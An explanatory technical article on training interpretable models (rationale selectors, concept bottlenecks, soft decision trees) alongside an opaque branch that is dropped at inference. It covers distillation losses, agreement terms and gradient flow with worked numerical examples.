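# Training an interpretable model with an opaque branch that is dropped at inference

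## What the two branches are and why they are trained together

Some machine-learning models have two branches during training but use only one at inference. One branch is accurate but opaque, meaning that a person cannot follow how it gets from the input to the prediction. The other predicts in a form that a person can follow, such as a short chain of decisions or a single quoted sentence. Developers use the opaque branch to help train the interpretable one, then drop the opaque branch so that every prediction comes from the branch people can inspect.

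*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) presents A2R, a model that predicts from the text of a BeerAdvocate review whether the reviewer liked one aspect of the beer, such as its smell. Reviewers rate appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. The model must base its answer on one sentence. A selector network gives every sentence in the review a weight, and a predictor receives the highest-weighted sentence with the others blanked out. The predictor then outputs a probability for each answer. During training, a second predictor reads the whole review, with each sentence counting in proportion to its weight. Both predictors are trained to give the right answer and to agree with each other. After training, the developers keep the selector and the one-sentence predictor and drop the whole-review predictor.

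The second predictor, which reads the whole review, is there because the first trains only on the sentences the selector passes to it. If the selector starts out picking sentences about the beer's colour, the first predictor becomes fairly good at inferring the smell rating from colour, because the ratings tend to be correlated, but stays bad at inferring it from anything else. Switching to the sentence about smell would then raise the loss, at least at first. The second predictor processes every sentence, so its errors can still move the weights towards the sentence about smell.

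### The basic terms

In A2R, the whole-review predictor is the opaque branch, the part of a model whose route from input to prediction a person cannot follow. Its sentence weights are not a reliable explanation of its output, because a sentence with a low weight can still change the prediction a good deal. The one-sentence predictor is the interpretable branch, the part that computes its prediction in a form a person can follow, here from a selected piece of text. Its appeal is the guarantee that text outside the selected sentence cannot reach the predictor. This guarantee is limited, because the selector processes the whole review to choose the sentence, and the predictor that turns the sentence into an answer is itself a neural network.

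The two branches often share a backbone, which is the set of layers that turn the raw input into features, the lists of numbers that later layers work from. In A2R, the predictors share a recurrent network, which processes the text word by word, and each has its own output layer. A head is an output layer plus any small layers that serve it alone.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, using examples with known answers. A loss function gives each prediction a number, larger for worse predictions. The training algorithm computes the gradient, which shows how quickly the loss would rise or fall as each parameter changes, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that would reduce the loss. Inference is the use of the trained model on new inputs. The parameters are fixed and there is no loss to compute, so a branch that contributes only to the loss can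 be dropped.

Most of the losses in this field build on cross-entropy. For a single example, it is $-\log q_y$, where $q_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $y$. The loss is about 0.11 when this probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. If the target is a probability $p_k$ for each possible answer $k$ instead of one correct answer, the loss is $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$.

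Distillation uses that second form. A student model is trained to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) explains why these targets carry more information than plain labels. A teacher that classifies a picture of a BMW gives only a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but that is still many times the probability it gives to "carrot", a difference that the label "BMW" doesn't include.

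A concept bottleneck model first predicts named human concepts and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues write this model as $f(g(x))$ in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). For a knee x-ray $x$, the network $g$ outputs scores for ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and $f$ turns those scores into a grade of arthritis. Training requires x-rays with concept labels from radiologists, but the trained model can grade new x-rays without them. A radiologist who sees that the model has scored an artefact in the image as a bone spur can overwrite that score and see how the grade changes. Such corrections are useful only if the "bone spur" score tracks actual bone spurs. Developers can estimate how well it does by comparing scores with labels on x-rays held out of training.

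A rationale is the part of an input text that a model selects and then uses alone to make its prediction. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) requires a rationale to be short and to suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. In its example, the rationale for a beer's five-star rating for looks is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The training data doesn't mark the right phrases, so the selector has to find them from the ratings. Training penalizes every word it selects and also every jump between selected and unselected words, which favours unbroken phrases.

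An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who consults a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

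### Three ways to connect the branches

The simplest approach is to train the two models one after the other. Developers train an opaque model to completion, freeze it, and use its outputs as targets for a separate interpretable model. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, did this with a tree that classifies images. Each inner node multiplies the image by a learned filter and turns the result into a probability of going right rather than left. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities, and the tree answers with those of the leaf it is most likely to reach. The filters on the path to that leaf explain the answer. Such trees are hard to train well from labels alone, because a node near the bottom gets only a small fraction of the examples and tends to overfit them. The neural network's probabilities make each example more informative,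 and the network can also label extra, unlabelled data. The tree works from raw pixels and shares no parameters with the network, so developers can delete the entire network, including its backbone, before shipping the tree.

A2R belongs to a different family, in which two heads with separate outputs train at the same time. The total loss is the sum of each head's loss and often an agreement loss, which penalises differences between the two heads' predictions. Gradients from both heads can reach the shared backbone. At inference the developers remove the opaque head, which consists of its output layer and anything that feeds only that layer. In A2R, these are the output layer and the weighted pooling of the whole review below it. The backbone stays, with parameters that the opaque head helped to set. Removing the opaque head after training does not change the interpretable head's output,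 because the interpretable head takes no input from it.

This design can also keep the opaque head and drop the readable one. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) attaches two heads to one language model. One head classifies the input, and the other learns to reproduce written reasoning that a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, supplied for each training example. Only the classification head runs at inference, which leaves an ordinary opaque classifier. Koh and colleagues describe a related problem in models that predict concepts. If a model predicts the concepts and the answer side by side from the same features, and the concepts serve only as an extra loss, then editing a concept does not change the answer. The concept scores may describe an x-ray accurately, but the model did not use them to grade it.

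It is also possible to combine the two outputs into a single prediction. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, give a plain version, a sum:

$$f(x) = F(c(x)) + r(x)$$

Here $c(x)$ is the concept scores, $F$ is a function simple enough to follow, such as a weighted sum, and $r$ is an opaque network that works directly from the input. In the running example, the concepts are roundness and size, the answer is "apple", and $r$ captures texture. An opaque path like $r$ is called a side-channel, or in many papers a residual, because it carries information to the prediction without going through the concepts. Developers add one because a list of concepts rarely covers everything relevant to the answer.

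Setting $r$ to zero switches the side-channel off, so in practice that network isn't run. This changes the prediction. As a made-up example, suppose roundness and size contribute −0.5 to the score for "apple" and texture contributes 2.0 through $r$. The full model's score is 1.5, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.82. Without $r$, the score is −0.5 and the probability is 0.38, so the model no longer calls the object an apple.

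Some side-channels are harder to remove because they are not a term in a sum that can be set to zero. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, cover designs in which one neural network takes in both the concepts and the side-channel's output, and others in which the side-channel picks which of several learned logic rules to apply to the concepts. Their general method is to replace the side-channel's output with something that does not depend on the input, such as the distribution of its values over the training data. They call this bottleneck mode, and the ordinary setting, with the side-channel running, default mode. In bottleneck mode, the network that computed the side-channel can be dropped, but the part that merges its output with the concepts has to stay and still needs a value in place of that output.

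### Where the idea came from

In 2006 Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil published model compression, a way to transfer what a large ensemble (many models whose predictions are averaged) had learned into one small model. Hinton and colleagues built on this in 2015 and called their version distillation. They compared it to an insect having one form for feeding and another for travel and reproduction. Similarly, a cumbersome model could extract structure from the data, and a lighter one could serve users.

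Caruana's group had trained the small model to match the teacher's logits, the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities. Hinton's group instead matched the probabilities computed after dividing the logits by a number they called the temperature. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, so that the ratios among very unlikely answers noticeably affect the loss. Hinton's group also showed that their method amounts to matching logits when the temperature is very high.

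*Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis, broadened the term "distillation" further, to cover any transfer from a cumbersome model to a convenient one. A decision tree can be convenient because people can read it, which is roughly the sense Frosst and Hinton took up in 2017. Distillation is still commonly used to make models smaller. In *Distilling a Geospatial Foundation Model into Compact Surface-Water Segmenters*, Schmalstieg, Müller and Samek (2026) use a frozen model of 300 million parameters to label satellite images of floods, then train far smaller student models on those labels for devices with little memory. In an optional variant, the student has side branches that exist only during training.

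Side branches of that kind have their own history. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built GoogLeNet, an image classifier 22 layers deep, and were concerned that the gradient might not get back from the output to the early layers in any useful strength. They attached two small extra classifiers to layers in the middle of the network. Each predicted the same 1,000 classes as the main output, and each added its loss to the total at a reduced weight:

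$$L = L_{\text{main}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{aux 1}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{aux 2}}$$

GoogLeNet discarded both extra heads at inference. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) disputed the original motive for them and argued that they act as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting noise in its training data. GoogLeNet had no interpretable part. The two-headed designs described above have the same structure, except that an interpretable head replaces GoogLeNet's main output.

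### The difference from post-hoc explanation

People have also fitted simple models to opaque ones to explain them. Lei and colleagues trace this back to the 1990s, when Thrun extracted if-then rules from trained neural networks, and Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees. In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed a local version, which queries the network on many variations of one input and fits a simple model to the outputs. Each new region of the input space needs a new simple model. These methods are post-hoc, meaning that the simple model explains the predictions of a network that is already trained and remains in use.

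Craven and Shavlik's trees and Frosst and Hinton's tree both learn from a neural network, and the same tree could serve either as a post-hoc explanation of the network or as the deployed model. The choice matters when the tree and the network disagree about a case. If the tree is a post-hoc explanation, the user gets the network's answer with a path through the tree that leads to a different one, so the explanation is wrong. If the tree is the deployed model, the user may well get a worse answer, since the network is usually more accurate, but the path through the tree shows how that answer was produced.

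Fidelity is how often one model's predictions match another's. Jacovi and Goldberg describe it as a test of explanations that are themselves models, so it suits a post-hoc tree, which fails as an explanation if its fidelity is low. Accuracy on the true labels is a better measure of a deployed tree, because low fidelity only shows that the tree learned something different from its teacher.

The need to find and edit concepts is a second reason to build in the interpretable part during training. Post-hoc methods can search a finished network for concepts such as "bone spur", but Koh and colleagues note that the search fails if the network never learned them, and that even a successful search gives no easy way to edit a concept and see how the answer changes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that interpretability constraints on language models work best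 while the internal representations are still forming, and that the standard training recipe allows only attribution after the fact, without guarantees.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue, however, that a model described as "inherently interpretable" should face the same tests of faithfulness as a post-hoc method, which would also apply to the deployed branch. Attention weights, like those A2R's opaque branch applies to its sentences, were once considered inherently interpretable too, but experiments later cast doubt on that claim.

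## The loss functions and the paths their gradients take

When the two branches have separate outputs, one formula covers most of the losses in use:

$$L = a\,L(\text{opaque}, \text{label}) + b\,L(\text{interpretable}, \text{label}) + \lambda\,D(\text{interpretable}, \text{opaque})$$

The first two terms are the two branches' label losses, usually cross-entropy, and $D$ is the agreement loss. Developers choose the weights $a$, $b$ and $\lambda$. A2R's loss has this form. The tree supervision loss that some developers use for decision trees is a version of the $b$ term.

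At least one branch has to learn from the labels, because two branches that answer 50% to everything agree perfectly. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) sets $b$ to zero. Its classifier trains on the labels. A smaller network, the interpreter, takes the classifier's hidden layers as input, computes a few dozen learned attributes and predicts from a weighted sum of them. The interpreter has no label loss of its own, so it learns the answers only by matching the classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the interpreter reached 84.0% accuracy and the classifier 84.5%. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the interpreter reached 86.8% and the classifier 90.5%.

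Setting $a$ to zero and freezing a trained opaque network gives ordinary distillation. Other designs keep every term. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) trains a classifier on full images and on images with most of the area masked. Its loss has a label term for each version, a term that matches the internal features of the two versions, and two terms that shape the mask, all with equal weight.

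### A worked example

For example, a yes-or-no question whose correct answer is yes has the label $y = 1$. Each branch outputs one logit, which the logistic function turns into a probability of yes. Here the interpretable branch gives $q = 0.5$ and the opaque branch gives $p = 0.8$. With cross-entropy, the gradient on a logit is the probability minus the label, so the interpretable logit receives $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. Because this gradient is negative, training raises the logit.

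The usual agreement loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the opaque branch's probabilities to the interpretable branch's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here it is $0.8\log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2\log(0.2/0.5)$, or about 0.19. If $p$ is fixed, this differs from the cross-entropy with soft targets only by a constant. Its gradient on the interpretable logit is therefore $q - p = -0.3$, which has the same form as before but with the opaque branch's probability in place of the label. With $b$ and $\lambda$ both at 1, the two gradients add up to −0.8, so the opaque branch has strengthened the update toward the correct label.

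Now suppose the opaque branch is wrong and gives 0.2. The agreement gradient becomes $0.5 - 0.2 = +0.3$, which cancels most of the label's −0.5 and leaves −0.2. A little algebra shows where this leads:

$$b(q-y) + \lambda(q-p) = (b+\lambda)(q-t), \qquad t = \frac{b\,y + \lambda\,p}{b+\lambda}$$

Training on the label and the opaque branch together is the same as training on one blended target $t$. With a label of 1 and equal weights, the target is 0.9 when the opaque branch gives 0.8 and 0.6 when it gives 0.2. At 0.6, the interpretable branch would still learn the right answer, but with little confidence. If the opaque branch gives 0.2 and its weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.67 times the label's weight $b$, the target drops below 0.5 and the interpretable branch learns the wrong answer. Blending can also help when the label is a clerical error and the opaque branch is right, because it moves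 the target toward the right answer.

### Choosing the agreement loss

KL is not symmetric, and swapping its arguments gives the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both branches with their average instead:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

*Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) notes that it is symmetric and bounded. Developers can also penalise the squared difference between the logits instead of comparing probabilities. The table gives the gradient that each loss sends to the interpretable branch's logit when that branch outputs a probability of 0.5.

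| Agreement loss | Opaque branch at 0.8 | Opaque branch at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(opaque ‖ interpretable) | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| The same at temperature 4, multiplied by 4² | −0.34 | −1.40 |
| Reverse KL(interpretable ‖ opaque) | −0.35 | −1.73 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| Half the squared difference of the logits | −1.39 | −6.91 |

Forward KL, in the first row, is the usual choice. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that the direction of the KL hardly matters if the student can reproduce the teacher and starts close to it. A small tree or a sum over a few concepts often can't reproduce a neural network, so the direction matters for interpretable branches. For models whose last layer is linear and feeds a softmax (the function that turns several logits into probabilities), Zucchet and Linderman prove that a student trained to convergence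 with forward KL is on average less certain than its teacher. Reverse KL usually makes the student more certain than the teacher, but makes it less certain when the teacher is too hard to imitate. If users see an interpretable model's probabilities, too little confidence is probably safer than too much.

Forward KL also recovers better when the student starts with too little probability on a correct answer. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) derives that the reverse KL gradient on an answer vanishes as the student's probability for that answer approaches zero. The forward KL gradient approaches $-p_k$, where $p_k$ is the teacher's probability for the answer, so it can raise the probability of an answer that the student has wrongly ruled out. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) distilled a language model with 1.82 billion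 parameters into a student with 546 million. The student's cross-entropy on real text was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL (lower is better).

Jensen-Shannon is attractive when the teacher is unreliable, because its gradient stays small however confident the teacher is. *Scaling Categorical Flow Maps* (2026) tried it for this reason in a model that teaches itself, and so has an imperfect teacher, and found reverse KL the least stable option. *PLD* (2025) reports classification accuracies of 69.83% with Jensen-Shannon, 68.46% with forward KL and 67.44% with reverse KL. In *SoftCLIP* (2023), however, Jensen-Shannon made training unstable, while an average of the two KL directions worked. The loss weights may explain part of the disagreement. When the branches are close, the Jensen-Shannon gradient is about a quarter of the KL gradient, so a comparison at the same $\lambda$ changes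 the strength of the loss as well as its formula.

A temperature $T$ changes the gradient on the interpretable logit to $(q^{(T)} - p^{(T)})/T$, where $q^{(T)}$ and $p^{(T)}$ are the interpretable and opaque branches' probabilities at that temperature. In the example, a temperature of 4 changes the opaque branch's probability from 0.8 to 0.586 and shrinks the gradient from −0.3 to −0.021. Hinton and colleagues therefore multiply the soft-target loss by $T^2$, which restores the gradient to about its original size, −0.34, and keeps the soft-target loss roughly in balance with the label loss as the temperature changes.

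A high temperature helps little on a yes-or-no question, which has no ranking of wrong answers to transfer. It helps more with ten handwritten digits. Hinton and colleagues' small network made 146 test errors when trained on labels alone and 74 with soft targets at temperature 20, close to the teacher's 67. For a student with only 30 units in each layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. This result is more relevant to interpretable branches, which are often small. Busbridge and colleagues found that a temperature of 1 was best for language models and that temperatures above 3 hurt small students most. They attribute the difference to the task. Because many next words are acceptable in a sentence, the student should learn the teacher's actual probabilities.

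*Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2021) found that squared error on the logits, the high-temperature limit, outperformed KL, but that KL at a low temperature worked better when labels were wrong. Squared error may be fragile because its gradient grows without limit as the opaque branch becomes more confident (last row of the table). Hinton and colleagues add that training barely constrains a network's very negative logits, so these could be mostly noise. Squared error therefore suits clean labels and an interpretable branch with enough capacity to follow the logits closely.

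Developers can also match internal features. *A Closer Look at Knowledge Distillation with Features, Logits, and Gradients* (2022) shows that bringing the student's features closer to the teacher's reduces the KL divergence between their outputs, assuming that both use the same classifier on top. This is most natural when both branches have the same architecture, as with the masked and full images above. A decision tree, for example, has no layer that corresponds to a layer of a neural network. Schmalstieg and colleagues had a milder mismatch, between a teacher and students of different architectures, and avoided it with optional side branches that predict the teacher's final output from several depths of the student. Developers can match explanations as well. *Joint learning of interpretation and distillation* (2020) trains a neural network to imitate a set of decision trees, and reports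 better predictions when the network also imitates the trees' explanation of each prediction.

### One-way and two-way training

The −0.3 in the worked example treats the opaque branch's 0.8 as a fixed target. If both branches are training, 0.8 is also a function of parameters, and the software that computes gradients will by default send one to the opaque branch as well:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial v} = p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right) = 0.16 \times 1.39 \approx +0.22$$

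Here $v$ is the opaque logit. The positive sign means that this gradient lowers $v$, moving the opaque branch's output from 0.8 towards 0.5. The branch's label gradient is $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$. With $a$ and $\lambda$ both at 1, the two gradients sum to +0.02, so this example moves the opaque branch slightly away from the right answer. If the branch had wrongly given 0.2, the gradient moving it towards 0.5 would have been −0.22, the same sign as the label gradient.

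A stop-gradient removes this pull. It passes the value 0.8 forward into the agreement loss but sends no gradient back. In this one-way training, the opaque branch trains only on the labels, while the interpretable branch trains on both the labels and the agreement loss. In models that add the two outputs, Barbiero and colleagues apply the stop-gradient in the other direction to shield the interpretable part from the opaque one.

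Two-way training lets gradients from the agreement loss reach both branches, or gives each branch its own agreement loss. *Deep Mutual Learning* (2017) introduced a standard version for two networks. Each network minimises its label loss plus a KL term that treats the other's output as the target. In the example, the opaque branch would receive a gradient of $p - q = +0.3$ from the agreement term, which would outweigh the gradient from its label loss.

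Training two models to agree may make the stronger one less accurate. *EAML* (2023) describes this problem in a system that classifies documents from their images and text, and changes the agreement loss to limit it. *BD-KD* (2022) found that students trained by mutual learning did worse when their partner was a larger network. Its own version, which balances the divergences, avoided this, and the larger network reached 78.76% accuracy, compared with 75.61% when trained alone. Parekh and colleagues also let gradients from the agreement loss reach the classifier, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, at 84.5% with the interpreter and 84.7% without it.

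Developers will delete the opaque branch, so a drop in its accuracy matters only if it makes the branch a worse teacher, and a slightly less accurate model can sometimes teach better. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) found that distillation fails when the student is too small to mimic the teacher, and that stopping the teacher's training early helps. A two-way loss, which pulls each branch toward the other, might have a similar effect by keeping the opaque branch easy enough for the interpretable one to mimic. One-way training, which pulls only the interpretable branch, is still the safer default when that branch is much weaker, because a two-way loss then does the most damage to the opaque branch.

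### What a shared backbone changes

A stop-gradient on the opaque output does not isolate the opaque branch if the two heads share a backbone. Suppose the backbone outputs features $h$, and the heads compute the logits $z = w \cdot h$ for the interpretable branch and $v = u \cdot h$ for the opaque one. With the stop-gradient in place and all weights at 1, the gradients on the logits are −0.8 and −0.2. The features receive both:

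$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = -0.8\,w - 0.2\,u$$

Moving the features a small step of size $\eta$ against this gradient changes the opaque logit by $\eta\,(0.8\,w\cdot u + 0.2\,u\cdot u)$. The first term comes entirely from the interpretable branch, and the agreement loss contributes three eighths of it. The opaque branch improves along with the interpretable one if $w$ and $u$ point in similar directions, but its prediction can get worse if they point in opposite directions, even though the gradient behind the first term does not pass through its output.

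*PIT-SUN* (2026), a method for predicting quantities in recommender systems, has the same arrangement. Its stop-gradient blocks one gradient path between two parts of the model, but the layers they share still receive gradients through another. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) covers the extreme case, in which one language model is both teacher and student and sees extra information only as the teacher. The stop-gradient applies within each step, but every update changes both teacher and student. Using a frozen copy of the model as the teacher would prevent this, but the paper argues that the copy's quality would then limit the student's.

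Developers can go further and block the interpretable head's gradient at the features, so that the backbone learns from the opaque head alone. The interpretable head must then use features learned for the opaque head's task. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar choice on a fraud detector. It froze an opaque classifier and trained a second model to predict concepts such as "suspicious delivery", then to reproduce the classifier's score from a weighted sum of those concepts. The concern was "task contamination", in which the gradient from the score damages concept predictions that were already correct.

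In joint training with the gradient unblocked, the model's scores matched those of a LightGBM classifier (a large set of decision trees) at 91.4%, calculated as 100% minus the average difference. Its concept predictions had an AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, of 76.4%. Training the concepts first and the score afterwards raised the AUC to 78.1% but lowered the match to 88.1%. Blocking the gradient during joint training gave the lowest values for both, a match of 87.2% and an AUC of 76.3%. The low AUC is odd because the concept part then learns only from concept labels, as it does in two-stage training. The difference probably comes from the settings that the search picked for each version. The concept test set also had only 506 transactions, so gaps of one or two points are weak evidence. The drop of three or four points in the match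 is better supported, and it results from training the concepts without the score's gradient.

### Two-way training for software defects

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Joint Learning Framework for Bridging Defect Prediction and Interpretation*, apply two-way training to code. The task is to predict whether a piece of software has a defect from measurements such as its number of lines. The opaque branch is a convolutional network and the interpretable branch is a soft decision tree of depth 4, of the kind Frosst and Hinton used. Unlike Frosst and Hinton, Xu and colleagues train both together:

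$$L = 1.4\,L(\text{network}, \text{label}) + 0.6\,L(\text{tree}, \text{label}) + 0.5\,D_{\text{output}} + 0.8\,D_{\text{feature}}$$

The label losses are squared errors. $D_{\text{output}}$ compares the branches' probabilities at a temperature of 100, and $D_{\text{feature}}$ is a squared difference between the branches' internal values after a function adjusts them to the same size. No stop-gradient appears, and Xu and colleagues say explicitly that the tree influences the network.

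Across 20 datasets, the network's average F-measure rose from 0.672 when it was trained alone to 0.771 when it was trained with the tree, and its AUC rose from 0.708 to 0.742. F-measure combines the share of defects the network finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The tree gave the same answer as the network in 86% of cases and the right answer in 80%. LIME, the post-hoc method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed, matched the network in 72% of cases.

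The jointly trained network's scores are identical to four decimal places on four datasets, which range from 549 to 9,466 examples. This looks like a copying error. Without those datasets, the gain in F-measure shrinks from 0.099 to 0.068, although the gain in AUC grows from 0.034 to 0.051. Xu and colleagues did not test a one-way version, so the experiment can't show whether the network improved because of the pull from the tree.

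As printed in Xu and colleagues, $D_{\text{output}}$ is a cross-entropy with the tree's probabilities as the target, so the network learns to match the tree. The loss also pushes the tree towards whichever class the network prefers, even after their probabilities agree. Parekh and colleagues print their agreement loss the same way round. The formula in Xu and colleagues also lacks the $T^2$ factor. Without it, the gradient at a temperature of 100 is roughly 10,000 times smaller than at a temperature of 1, unless the logits are very large. If the code follows the formula, almost all of the pull between the branches comes from $D_{\text{feature}}$.

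### Choosing and scheduling λ

For a given $b$, $\lambda$ sets the opaque branch's share of the blended target $t$, which is $\lambda/(b+\lambda)$. When the teacher is already trained, a large share usually works. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the labels than on the soft targets. Busbridge and colleagues varied the share from 0 to 1 in language models and found that results were mostly flat above 0.5. Smaller shares were better only when the teacher was particularly weak.

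At the start of joint training, the opaque branch's outputs are close to random, and an agreement loss at full strength would teach the interpretable branch to copy them. Parekh and colleagues found that using all their losses from the start often led to very poor training. They left out the agreement loss for the first two epochs (passes through the training data), added it in the third, and added the penalties that keep the explanations short in the fourth. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) first trains a classifier alone, then alternates between training it and training a network that learns which parts of the image to mask, holding the classifier fixed while the masking network learns. Later in training, the opaque branch can get too far ahead for the interpretable branch to imitate. When this happens, *Switchable Online Knowledge Distillation* (2022) pauses the teacher's training until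 the student catches up.

If $\lambda$ is too small, the opaque branch has little effect on the interpretable one, except through a shared backbone. In designs like Parekh and colleagues', where $b$ is zero, the interpretable branch barely learns to predict. Bento and colleagues trained about 400 models with different values of $\lambda$, which in their loss weighs matching the classifier against predicting the concepts. Values near 0 gave good concept predictions but a poor match, values near 1 gave the reverse, and the best compromises were near 0.5.

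If $\lambda$ is too large, the interpretable branch copies the opaque branch's mistakes, and the agreement loss does not reveal them. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, prove this for a simplified setting in which the correct answers depend on a factor that the teacher cannot represent, and the student trains only on the teacher's outputs. As that factor becomes more important, the student's error against the correct answers rises, but its error against the teacher stays the same. Developers therefore need to check the interpretable branch against held-out labels as well.

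A large $\lambda$ can also ruin the explanation even when accuracy and agreement are high. When Parekh and colleagues set the agreement weight too high, each attribute came to respond to a single class, and only one attribute was active for any given image. The interpreter matched the classifier well, but its attributes only restated the predicted class. This happened on a set of sketches, where they had to cut the weight to 0.1 from the 0.5 that had worked on digits and clothes.

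## Decision trees trained with a neural network

TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's method, extracts a decision tree from a trained network. According to a survey of models that combine neural networks and trees (Li, Song and colleagues, 2022), TREPAN queries the network at each node to find the split that would most increase the tree's fidelity to the network. When there are too few real examples, it generates artificial ones and labels them with the network's answers.

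### The soft decision tree

Frosst and Hinton also started from a finished network, but they used gradient descent to train all the tree's nodes together instead of choosing one split at a time. In their tree, the probability that node $i$ sends an input $x$ to the right is

$$p_i(x) = \sigma(\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i))$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $w_i$ is the node's filter and $b_i$ is a constant. A larger $\beta$ makes the decision sharper. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its leaf. If the root sends a picture right with probability 0.9 and the next node sends it left with probability 0.8, the probability of reaching that leaf is 0.72.

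The loss compares the class probabilities at every leaf with a target:

$$L(x) = -\sum_\ell P_\ell(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q_{\ell k}$$

Here $P_\ell$ is the probability of reaching leaf $\ell$, $Q_{\ell k}$ is the probability that leaf gives class $k$, and $T_k$ is the target for that class. The loss follows Frosst and Hinton's verbal description. Their printed formula has an extra logarithm around the sum, which can't be right because the sum is negative. Minimising the loss moves each leaf's probabilities toward the targets of the inputs that reach it. It also changes the filters so that more inputs go to leaves whose probabilities already match their targets.

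When the tree trains on labels alone, $T_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With the network as teacher, $T_k$ mixes the label with the network's probabilities, like the blended target $t$ in the previous section. If the network assigns a handwritten 3 a small probability of being an 8, that image trains the leaves on both digits.

Training sometimes stalled because a node sent almost every input to the same branch, which put its logistic function in a nearly flat region where the gradient is close to zero. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven splits and halved its strength at each level down the tree. A weaker penalty makes sense near the bottom, where a node may handle only two classes, one much more common than the other.

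On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on labels alone and 96.76% when distilled from the teacher, a convolutional network with 99.21% accuracy. Distillation closed about half the gap between the tree and the teacher. On Letter, a dataset that describes capital letters by numerical attributes, it closed only about a sixth.

The filters are easiest to follow when they can be drawn as pictures. In a smaller digit tree, one node near the bottom separates 3s from 8s, and its filter responds to the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In a tree that predicts the outcome of Connect 4 games, the first filter separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. A filter over the attributes in the Letter dataset can't be drawn this way, so the reader has only a list of weights to interpret.

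Better training methods have since reduced the need for a teacher. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) trains a hard tree directly on the labels. A hard tree sends each input down a single path. Each node computes a weighted sum of the input's features and sends the input right if the sum is positive. The method rewrites the tree as a small neural network with one output score per leaf. A leaf's score adds up the absolute values of all the nodes' sums, excluding any node on the leaf's path that would send the input away from that leaf.

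For example, suppose the root's sum is +2 and its right child's sum is −0.5. The tree sends this input right and then left, to a leaf that gets the full score of 2.5. The neighbouring leaf gets 2.0, the score without the 0.5, and the leaf to the left of the root gets 0.5, the score without the 2. The leaf that the hard tree would choose always scores highest, so developers can train on the scores with ordinary gradient descent and convert the result back into exactly the same tree.

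| Dataset | Soft tree, labels only | Soft tree, with teacher | Teacher | Hard tree, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% | 96.16% |
| Connect 4 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported | 82.03% |
| Letter | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% | 89.19% |

The last column comes from Panda and colleagues and the others from Frosst and Hinton. The two groups may have split the data differently, and the hard tree for Letter is one level deeper. Still, the hard tree beats the distilled one on two of the three datasets and comes close on the third. This suggests that Frosst and Hinton's teacher partly compensated for a weak training method. A teacher could still improve a tree trained by the newer method.

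Neither approach scales well to photographs. Panda and colleagues note that a tree needs so many leaves to handle complex shapes in images that it loses its advantages. A common compromise is to have a neural network turn the image into features and use those features as the tree's input.

### Neural-Backed Decision Trees

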